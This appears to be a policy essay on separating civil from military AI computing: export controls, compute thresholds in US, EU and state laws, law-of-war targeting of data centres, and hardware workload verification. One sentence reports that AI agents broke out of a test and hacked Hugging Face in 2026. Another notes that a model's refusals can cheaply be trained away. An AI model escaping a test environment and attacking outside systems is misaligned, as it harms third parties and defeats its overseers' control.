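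Supporters of the controls also point to how few chips China could make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese manufacturer, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The following winter and spring, the United States approved licences covering more than four times as many. If his estimate was right, delivering them all would have greatly increased China's supply, even allowing for growth in Huawei's output. This makes the controls look effective and the licences hard to justify on military grounds.

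Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the H20 decision in April 2025, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In October, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Critics of the controls argue that these lost sales now fund Huawei's research. One critic had already told the bureau that the 2022 rule significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of materials. The bureau accepted that this could happen, but said that it had aimed the controls at goods China could not make for itself.

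The slow deliveries of 2026 partly support Huang, because a government desperate for chips would hardly have turned H200s away. Beijing apparently thought that protecting its own manufacturers was worth some delay. But Washington caused part of the shift to Chinese chips by changing its rules so often. A company planning a data centre in 2025 could buy the H20 in March, not in May, and perhaps again in August, so even a buyer who preferred Nvidia had good reason to look for another supplier.

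Smuggling makes all these figures less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough to equip many clusters the size of DeepSeek's, but it is far fewer than the 3.4 million chips that companies later asked to sell, which suggests that the limits held back much trade.

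All of this evidence covers sales, production and civilian models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the limits by their effect on weapons. When the bureau invited comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter cited research finding that China's military systems mostly use older, Chinese-made chips, which the limits would barely affect. The bureau conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design new weapons. It did not estimate how much the limits had delayed the missiles or the supercomputers.

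## Thresholds for training runs and computing clusters

Export officials score each AI chip separately, so the score does not measure how much computation goes into one model. Since 2022, governments have also set thresholds for the speed of whole clusters and for the total operations in a training run. Most of these rules require a developer to report on a model or test it, and are not meant to identify military work.

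### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set three reporting thresholds. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical top speed of $10^{20}$ operations a second. The report had to include the cluster's location and total computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*.

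The cluster threshold and the main training threshold fit together:

$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}.$$

At 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, the run would take about a month. Officials could therefore learn from the cluster report where a very large model could be trained within weeks, before training began. The owner of a cluster a tenth as fast did not have to report the machine, but would have had to report any training run long enough to exceed $10^{26}$ operations.

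The order did not specify the length of the numbers in these operations. Reaching the cluster threshold takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but only about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers. The export score for chips avoids this problem because it accounts for bit length.

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by their dangerous abilities. According to CNAS (2023), these included helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. Officials cannot read such abilities off a data sheet, so the order used the number of operations as a proxy. It required companies to disclose to the government their planned training runs, the security of their models' weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

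In a CNAS commentary, Paul Scharre pointed out that a threshold based on the number of training operations can miss large changes in a model's behaviour. Training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but someone who has the finished model can often train away its refusal to do dangerous tasks for a few hundred dollars, adding almost nothing to the number of operations.

The lower threshold for biology was reasonable because biological models are usually much smaller than language models and their data relate more directly to one particular danger. But the choice of data can matter more than the amount of computation. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, released a genetic model called Evo 2, trained with about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, some twenty times the biological threshold. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans,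 animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Including them would have barely changed the number of operations.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after about 15 months, according to Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. A week earlier, the diffusion rule had used $10^{26}$ operations to decide which unpublished model weights needed an export licence. Officials had chosen that number for reporting little more than a year before, and it was no better a measure of danger when they used it for licensing.

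### A supercomputer by volume

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a separate definition of a supercomputer to American export law in October 2022. The definition covers a system that can theoretically perform $10^{17}$ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter who knows that goods will go into such a machine in China or another embargoed country needs a licence, even for some goods that would otherwise need none.

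About 1,500 H100s reach this threshold, compared with the 101,000 needed for the executive order's cluster. Of the rules discussed here, this one is the most closely tied to military work, because the bureau justified it by pointing to weapons design. But the definition applies equally to a weather service's computer and a missile laboratory's. The limit on space presumably keeps officials from adding up every server on a large site, but the same chips could fall outside the definition if their owner spread them across a bigger hall.

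### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, but computation alone does not settle how a model is classified. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a large scale across society. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities warrant it.

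The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its capability test is unlikely to be meant for finding military models.

California's SB 53 uses $10^{26}$ operations to define a "frontier model". Anyone who deploys a new one must publish a transparency report, according to the National Law Review, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the requirements apply only when both the compute and revenue thresholds are met, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, which adds a kind of user test to the capability test. The law addresses catastrophic harm, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarises as a single incident likely to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers exempted risks from the federal government's lawful activity, according to a California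 Assembly committee's analysis, so this law too excludes much of what an army might do with a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computation threshold. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

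| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Claims to identify military work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | $10^{26}$ operations, $10^{23}$ for biology, $10^{20}$ a second for clusters | Reports to the government | No |
| US export definition of a supercomputer | $10^{17}$ 64-bit operations a second in a limited space | Licence for goods going into the machine | Partly: military reasons, but civil machines covered |
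| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ operations | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | No |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Published reports, with more duties for large companies | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $10^{26}$ operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports for large companies | No |

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill whose threshold combined $10^{26}$ operations with a minimum training cost. He objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses $10^{26}$ operations. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm.

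### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is the fullest defence of these rules. They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer study. Tests of those models would then determine what precautions a developer must take.

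Their case rests mostly on convenience. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. For a standard language model, the estimate needs only two figures:

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ the number of words or word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion such values and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took roughly $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This puts it above the European threshold and below the American ones. A cloud company that rented out the chips could check the total without seeing the developer's methods. And because computation costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

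In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued that fixed thresholds will soon miss risky models because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which a Llama model with only 8 billion outperformed the next year.

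The difference in model size makes this example look more damaging than it is. The small Llama model was 22 times smaller than Falcon but learned from over four times as much text, so by the formula above its training took about a fifth as many operations. A fivefold gain in one year is still a serious problem for a threshold that legislators may leave unchanged for five years, though both models were well below $10^{25}$ operations.

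Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. This is fair about over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some testing. It does not address under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. The first filter therefore has to catch nearly all dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones.

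### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A filter set at that level would miss these models. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in models' abilities in recent years.

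On a plain reading of SB 53, a Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, so Anthropic owes no transparency report for it. The company is still covered as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, which is likely. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread backslashN's Shortform (2026), noted that Kaplan wrote only of "most" models, so the largest may well have used more compute.

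The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify the count. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations on 8-bit numbers, and cut that estimate sharply after Kaplan's post. Only someone with private information, such as a cloud provider with usage records, could have made a better estimate. The researchers whose estimates were used in earlier forecasts of how many models a fixed threshold would cover also had only public information.

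### How fast the number goes stale

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability takes $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it takes

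$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{t}}.$$

After three years, a model that once needed $10^{26}$ operations would need about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$, below even the European threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* repeats an older rule of thumb that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the same model would still need about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations after three years. The two rates would call for very different laws, and Kaplan's account fits the faster rate better.

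Neither rate applies evenly to every developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient but a run of $10^{20}$ only 1.1 times as efficient. A small laboratory may therefore gain much less than sixfold a year, and the calculation above probably exaggerates what it could do with $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. This gives some support to thresholds, but little reassurance when the models below them come from a leading company.

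Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, or society may get better at withstanding attacks. As chips become cheaper, small firms will cross the threshold too, and supervising them all will cost more. Hooker preferred a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by covering a fixed share of the largest models. Such a rule would keep the number of reports manageable, but each year it would exempt models that were still as dangerous as when the government first covered them. The same thing happened with supercomputers each time the US government raised its limit.

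### Training after training, and thinking at length

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then improve it by other methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. Laws differ on which stages count toward a computing threshold. California's law counts fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and reinforcement learning. The European Act also suggests counting computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because in 2024 the later stages usually added only about 1 per cent to the computation, and at most about 14 per cent.

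Their own figures show the danger of leaving those stages out. They cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. A model pretrained with $10^{25}$ operations could then perform like one pretrained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$, and the upper figure is twice the American threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a broad index of abilities and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Google's leading model of November 2025 scored 154 on the same index, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI also found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over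 two years as over the previous two, and that the change roughly coincided with the growing use of reinforcement learning.

This is a strong objection to a measure that counts only pretraining. It is a weaker objection to California's measure, which includes reinforcement learning, but the law still counts all operations equally, even though an operation in one stage may add far more ability than an operation in another.

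Training thresholds do not count the computation a model uses when it answers. In December 2024 François Chollet, who designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, reported that an early version of o3 had solved 75.7 per cent of them with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts, and 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5 per cent. Its training total was the same in both tests. A cluster threshold would partly cover this, since a very fast cluster can run models as well as train them. Heim and Koessler mention this difference between the two kinds of threshold in a footnote, and it is now a better argument for cluster thresholds than it was when they wrote.

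Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies instead set limits on pretraining loss and other measures, and pass each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because a better algorithm lowers it and so brings the limit closer. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit would therefore give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems. The company also takes the measurements itself and chooses the text they depend on, so a regulator would find loss harder to check than a bill for chips.

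### Just under the line

A threshold on a smooth scale also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that the law's critics worry about this. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts computation also gets a weaker model, so evasion is partly self-defeating. That is true of large cuts, but small ones have little effect. In a formula that Kaplan and other researchers published in 2020, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. A run of $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would therefore have a loss only about half a per cent higher than one of $10^{26}$, and the developer would avoid the reports. Computation has no equivalent of the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb, on which the American law of 1946 based its production test.

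A threshold for training runs is of little use if the rules for models above it miss cases like the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and carried out the hack, but California's government said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

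California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the definition of "frontier model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell early and simply if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. These considerations favour counting operations over testing abilities. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but now only the legislature can do so. If it lowered the threshold to the European level, a tenth of the current one, the law would cover many more of the models that Kaplan described. But if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, developers could achieve the same capability with a tenth of the computation after about 15 months.

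## Classifying by use and by user

A count of training operations shows how much computation went into a model, but not who will use the model or for what. Rules based on use and user address these questions directly, but they can separate civil from military work only if officials can observe the use or identify the user. This is much harder for computing in a data centre than for a lorry full of shells.

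### What an army may attack

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines which objects armed forces may attack. Such an object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Customary law applies the same definition to countries that never joined the protocol, including the United States, Israel and Iran.

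"Nature" is much like a design test and covers objects such as tanks and naval guns. "Use" means what an object is used for now, and "purpose" means what its owner intends to use it for. The article does not mention ownership or set a capability threshold. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, adds that the rule neither lists protected objects nor sets a level of civilian importance that makes an object safe.

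Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, concludes that under this rule a data centre is not a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that an army now uses. It has to be supporting military work at the time of the attack, or be about to. The laws on AI training instead count the operations used to train a model, regardless of who runs it afterwards.

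The Riken cyclotrons would have counted as civilian under Article 52(2) by November 1945, because the army's uranium project had ended in May and Nishina's permit was for biology and medicine. But the article governs attacks in war, so even if it had existed then, it would not have stopped an occupying army from disarming a defeated country.

### Strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after its war with the United States and Israel began, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone aimed at something else. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls the attacks the first documented deliberate military strikes on commercial data centres.

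Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but according to Just Security that contract does not make its buildings targets. These data centres could be targets only if armed forces were using them or intended to, and no public evidence shows that they were. American rules generally keep Pentagon data inside the United States or on its bases. An attacker in doubt must presume that an object is civilian. The law requires an attacker to identify an object's military role before attacking it, but Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy.

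Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that the attacks were likely war crimes, while Just Security says there is too little public information for a definite verdict. Even a careful attacker would have struggled to get that information, because data centres keep the details of what they host confidential. A test based on use can therefore fail because outsiders don't know how a data centre is being used.

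In October, Ukraine struck three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest search company. According to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026), one reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI, and another housed the third. A capability test would have picked out these two sites. But President Zelensky defended the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, and retaliation is not a criterion in Article 52(2). Russia had at least claimed that the Ukrainian centres were supporting the armed forces.

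Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, describes how the outages affected taxis, payments, airport websites and glucose monitors. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that drones also hit a data centre of the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Experts expected repairs to take months or years.

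### How much military use is enough?

The law of war has no "dual-use" category, so an object is either civilian or a military objective. On the prevailing view, if an army's use of one part of a building meets the definition of a military objective, the whole building becomes a lawful target. If an army rents one of a data centre's twenty halls to plan its operations, lawyers disagree about how much the other nineteen matter.

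An attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible target does not count towards this harm, so damage to the nineteen halls would not count, although injuries to people inside or nearby would. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count damage to those halls and, if feasible, find a way to disable only the one the army uses. Under the American view, a use test can be as over-inclusive as a crude capability test, since one military tenant is enough to expose every other tenant's servers to attack. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin document the wide range of dual-use objects that American aircraft struck in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018.

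The word "purpose" could also make capability relevant to the rule again. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, law professors at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that a data centre may qualify before any army uses it. They think a military contract can be enough to show intended future use, and that exceptionally powerful computers (their example is El Capitan, the American weapons supercomputer) may qualify because an army could use them for battlefield simulations.

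Davit Khachatryan takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), about Ukrainian strikes on more than twenty warehouses of a Russian online retailer. He argues that an attacker needs evidence that an object will serve the military, and that "mere capacity for military application" is not enough. Otherwise every shop that sells electronics in a country at war would be a target. He also argues that the law judges each building separately, whoever owns it. Iran's Tasnim news agency ignored that principle in March, in a warning recorded by the digital rights group SMEX, when it called American companies that had supplied the Israeli military legitimate targets.

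Khachatryan has the better case, because the presumption in favour of civilian status would mean little if processing power alone could overcome it. El Capitan does little to support Alcala and Nasu, because the United States bought it for weapons work, so its use and design are enough to classify it as military, whatever its speed. Tuolumne, which has the same design but is used for open science, would be a harder example for them. They do accept that an attacker also needs a definite advantage, which may be missing if the enemy can move the work to another computer.

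### Chemicals and their purposes

A similar problem arose with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, because industry uses many poisons. Manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. According to the treaty text published by its inspection body, the OPCW, toxic chemicals are weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

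The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. They also include military purposes that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity, so an army can keep a poisonous rocket fuel. The convention therefore does not ban a chemical just because an army owns it. Its test for munitions is based on design and covers devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing poison.

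The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which it uses with quantity thresholds to decide what governments must declare and inspectors may check. A new nerve agent that isn't listed is still a weapon if its maker means to use it as one. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance, a site must declare its plans if it expects to make more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene. India's authority, NACWC, puts the inspection threshold for these chemicals at 200 tonnes. A plant making 100 tonnes of phosgene a year must therefore file a declaration but does not face routine inspection. For the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals, inspections start at 10 kilograms.

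The convention measures a plant's capacity by the process it uses or, if it is not yet running, the process its owner plans to use. A similar rule for uranium would have covered all of the roughly 90 calutrons planned at Tarmiya, not only the eight that worked.

The quantity of a chemical is good evidence of its purpose because peaceful needs are limited. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs grams of nerve agent, and there is no peaceful explanation for a hundred tonnes. Quantity is weaker evidence for AI chips, since an ordinary AI company may want as many as it can get. But an official could still question an amount that doesn't fit the customer's business, such as 20,000 chips rented by a chain of dental clinics.

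### Who is renting the chips?

In September 1945, American officials applied a use test to Japanese physics, banning only research aimed at mass separation of isotopes. The United States now applies a use test to AI chips, in addition to performance limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) that access to advanced chips for training models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence work in China and other embargoed countries.

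An exporter may need a licence if it knows that a model will serve such an end. The law firm A&O Shearman says that "knowledge" includes having reason to know, and that the rule can apply even to goods not on the Commerce Control List. The rule covers sales to a cloud company that will train models for Chinese customers. It also covers services, such as contract work by Americans, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. A model for scheduling army lorries might fall outside this statement, because military intelligence is only part of what an army does, but the older rule on military end uses could still apply.

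A seller can rarely tell how a customer will use a model, so the bureau recommended checking things a seller can find out. These include where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether a data centre can supply more than 10 megawatts to advanced chips. A data centre that can do so "merits additional scrutiny", according to a summary on Mondaq. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on fewer than a third as many chips.

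In practice, the bureau uses a capability test to choose which data centres to examine and a user test to guess at the use. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, thinks the statement puts cloud companies on notice about their Chinese customers, which may let the bureau treat them as having known about a violation. A Chinese hospital group training a model to read scans would face the same first questions as a missile designer, who might avoid them by renting through a company in a third country.

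Customer checks by cloud companies are meant to close that gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider can check a name, an address and a method of payment, which show who opened the account but not necessarily who will receive the model.

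The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report chips that turned up somewhere else. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so if the answer arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the chip is at most

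$$d = \frac{300\,t}{2} = 150\,t \ \text{kilometres}$$

away. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. This could expose a chip that somebody had smuggled from Malaysia to China. It would reveal nothing about a chip that stayed in Malaysia while a customer in Shanghai rented it, which is why the bureau wrote a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

### What the electricity shows

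Researchers have also tried to tell from outside what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, using seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI programs. They then used a classifier to sort the traces into training, inference (running a finished model) and other computation.

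It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not met before. They also report an F1 score, which for each class combines the share $P$ of its labels that are right with the share $R$ of real cases it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score averaged 0.955 across the three classes, so the classifier did well on more than just the most common class. Training was distinguishable because the chip's power draw changes when it updates the model's internal numbers.

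A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, and a 3 per cent error rate would mislabel about 520 of them. An inspector would therefore have to judge a chip by many hours of readings. The result also comes from one chip, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes a similar approach, using counters already in Nvidia's chips, so inspectors don't need to fit a probe and the chip doesn't slow down. But the inspectors have to trust the readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building the reporting into secure hardware, so inspectors can be more confident that a report came from the right chip.

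An inspector can also start from the owner's declared use and check whether the actual use matches it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that is trained only on the declared work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

All these methods identify kinds of computation, and "military" is not one of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a model's chip activity looks very similar whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Even the line between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike, while models gain more of their ability from computation during inference.

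An inspector would have to read the training data or the customers' questions to learn what the work is about. These can include medical records, trade secrets and, in a military data centre, war plans. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes ways to verify some properties of a workload without direct access to code or data, which could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed within a declared size. But checks that keep the data private mostly cannot show whether the work is military, and a check that could would expose the owner's data. Nuclear inspection is easier in this respect because weighing uranium reveals few of its owner's secrets.

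### One model, two kinds of customer

A commercial AI model can answer a schoolteacher and an army planner within the same second, using the same chips in the same data centre. Classifying by use would therefore require a decision about each request, and classifying by user would require one about each account.

In the United States this mixing is official policy. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon works on commercial clouds but keeps classified data separate, which reduces the overlap but doesn't end it. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly remained in use during the American operation against Iran that began in February 2026, and Just Security presumes that it ran in Amazon's data centres. Buzatu writes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify and rank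 about 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The Chinese record consists largely of research papers, patents and tenders. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use. Within days, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, though the model remained forbidden to the Chinese army.

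Reuters reported in October 2025 that army tenders had mentioned DeepSeek's models and that the state arms maker Norinco said one of its military vehicles ran on DeepSeek. Tenders and company claims are better evidence of what the army wants and what its suppliers advertise than of what its units use.

DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama. An army can run such a model on its own servers, where no cloud company checks who is using it. A rule that classified the training data centre by how the model is used would have to treat DeepSeek's cluster as military because of what strangers did with the model.

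### Do contracts and audits still help?

Defenders of use and user rules can reply that a check does not have to catch everybody. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 customers rent large clusters and 10 of them are doing weapons work. A provider that asks about owners and purposes flags 8 of the 10, along with 50 of the others. About 14 per cent of the flagged customers (8 in 58) are then doing weapons work, compared with 1 per cent of all customers. The provider has good reason to look more closely at those 58, but not to cut them all off. Even a fairly unreliable check can therefore save an auditor a lot of time.

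At least one provider has enforced its contract terms against a military customer. In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200 of the Israeli military, which had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft did not discover the breach itself but acted after journalists exposed it. The company said it had confirmed parts of their account from its own business records, without reading the customer's confidential data. Israel also used Amazon's cloud, so its military still had computing power after losing one supplier.

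Anthropic had less success against its own government. It refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to Just Security, Hegseth still planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months. A supplier can refuse to renew a contract, but it is poorly placed to enforce its terms on a customer that also regulates it.

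These cases suggest that use rules help most when the supplier runs the model itself and can switch off access, and least after a model has been published, as with ChatBIT, because the supplier can neither see the use nor stop it. User rules can force a weapons programme to rent through front companies, which costs more and leaves records that investigators may find later. Even with both kinds of rule, an official can't be certain enough to classify a whole data centre as civil or military.

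Armed forces could make classification by user easier by keeping their work in separate buildings. The law of war already requires them to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and North Korean hackers who attacked it in 2017 did not reach civilian data. Amazon also sells the Pentagon self-contained data centres, separate from its civilian ones. With such separation, an inspector or an enemy could classify most buildings by who occupies them. But Israel argues that commercial clouds offer chips and storage that its own centres cannot match, and an army that agrees has good reason to keep sharing buildings with banks and hospitals.

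## How far the comparison of cyclotrons with AI clusters holds

Officials who cannot see how a computer is being used tend to judge it by its capability. The older cases suggest when that test is adequate. A limit on the output of bomb material would have spared Nishina's cyclotrons and covered Y-12, but the limits on supercomputers were out of date within a few years.

Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, on subjects including wartime secrecy, international inspection and liability for accidents. But no scholarly work on AI governance seems to discuss cyclotrons or calutrons, so the four conditions proposed here, and the scores that follow from them, are inferred from the history and are not an established test.

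### Four conditions

A capability test works only if the weapon depends on a measurable output. An atomic bomb requires kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, so Congress could write a workable production-rate clause in 1946.

For a threshold to work, research must also need far less of that output than a weapon does. Otherwise it will either cover laboratories or miss weapons plants.

A threshold on a machine's performance works only if the link between performance and output is stable. The danger comes from the output, so if that link changes, officials will soon be enforcing the wrong threshold.

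Lastly, converting a research machine to weapons work has to be slow and visible, so that officials can leave the machine alone and still step in if somebody starts to rebuild it. If the owner can convert it overnight, officials must either treat it as a weapons machine from the start or risk finding out too late.

Let $R$ be the highest performance that research needs and $W$ the lowest that a weapons programme needs. A threshold $T$ separates the two if

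$$R < T < W.$$

Suppose that better methods divide $W$ by a factor $g$ every year while research machines stay the same size. The gap then closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln(W/R)}{\ln g} \ \text{years}.$$

Y-12 produced more than 100 million times as much as a laboratory spectrograph. The amount of uranium in a bomb hardly changes, so $g$ is close to 1 and a gap that wide lasts for decades. If AI had an equally wide gap and developers became six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the gap would close in about ten years, and a tenfold gap would close in 15 months.

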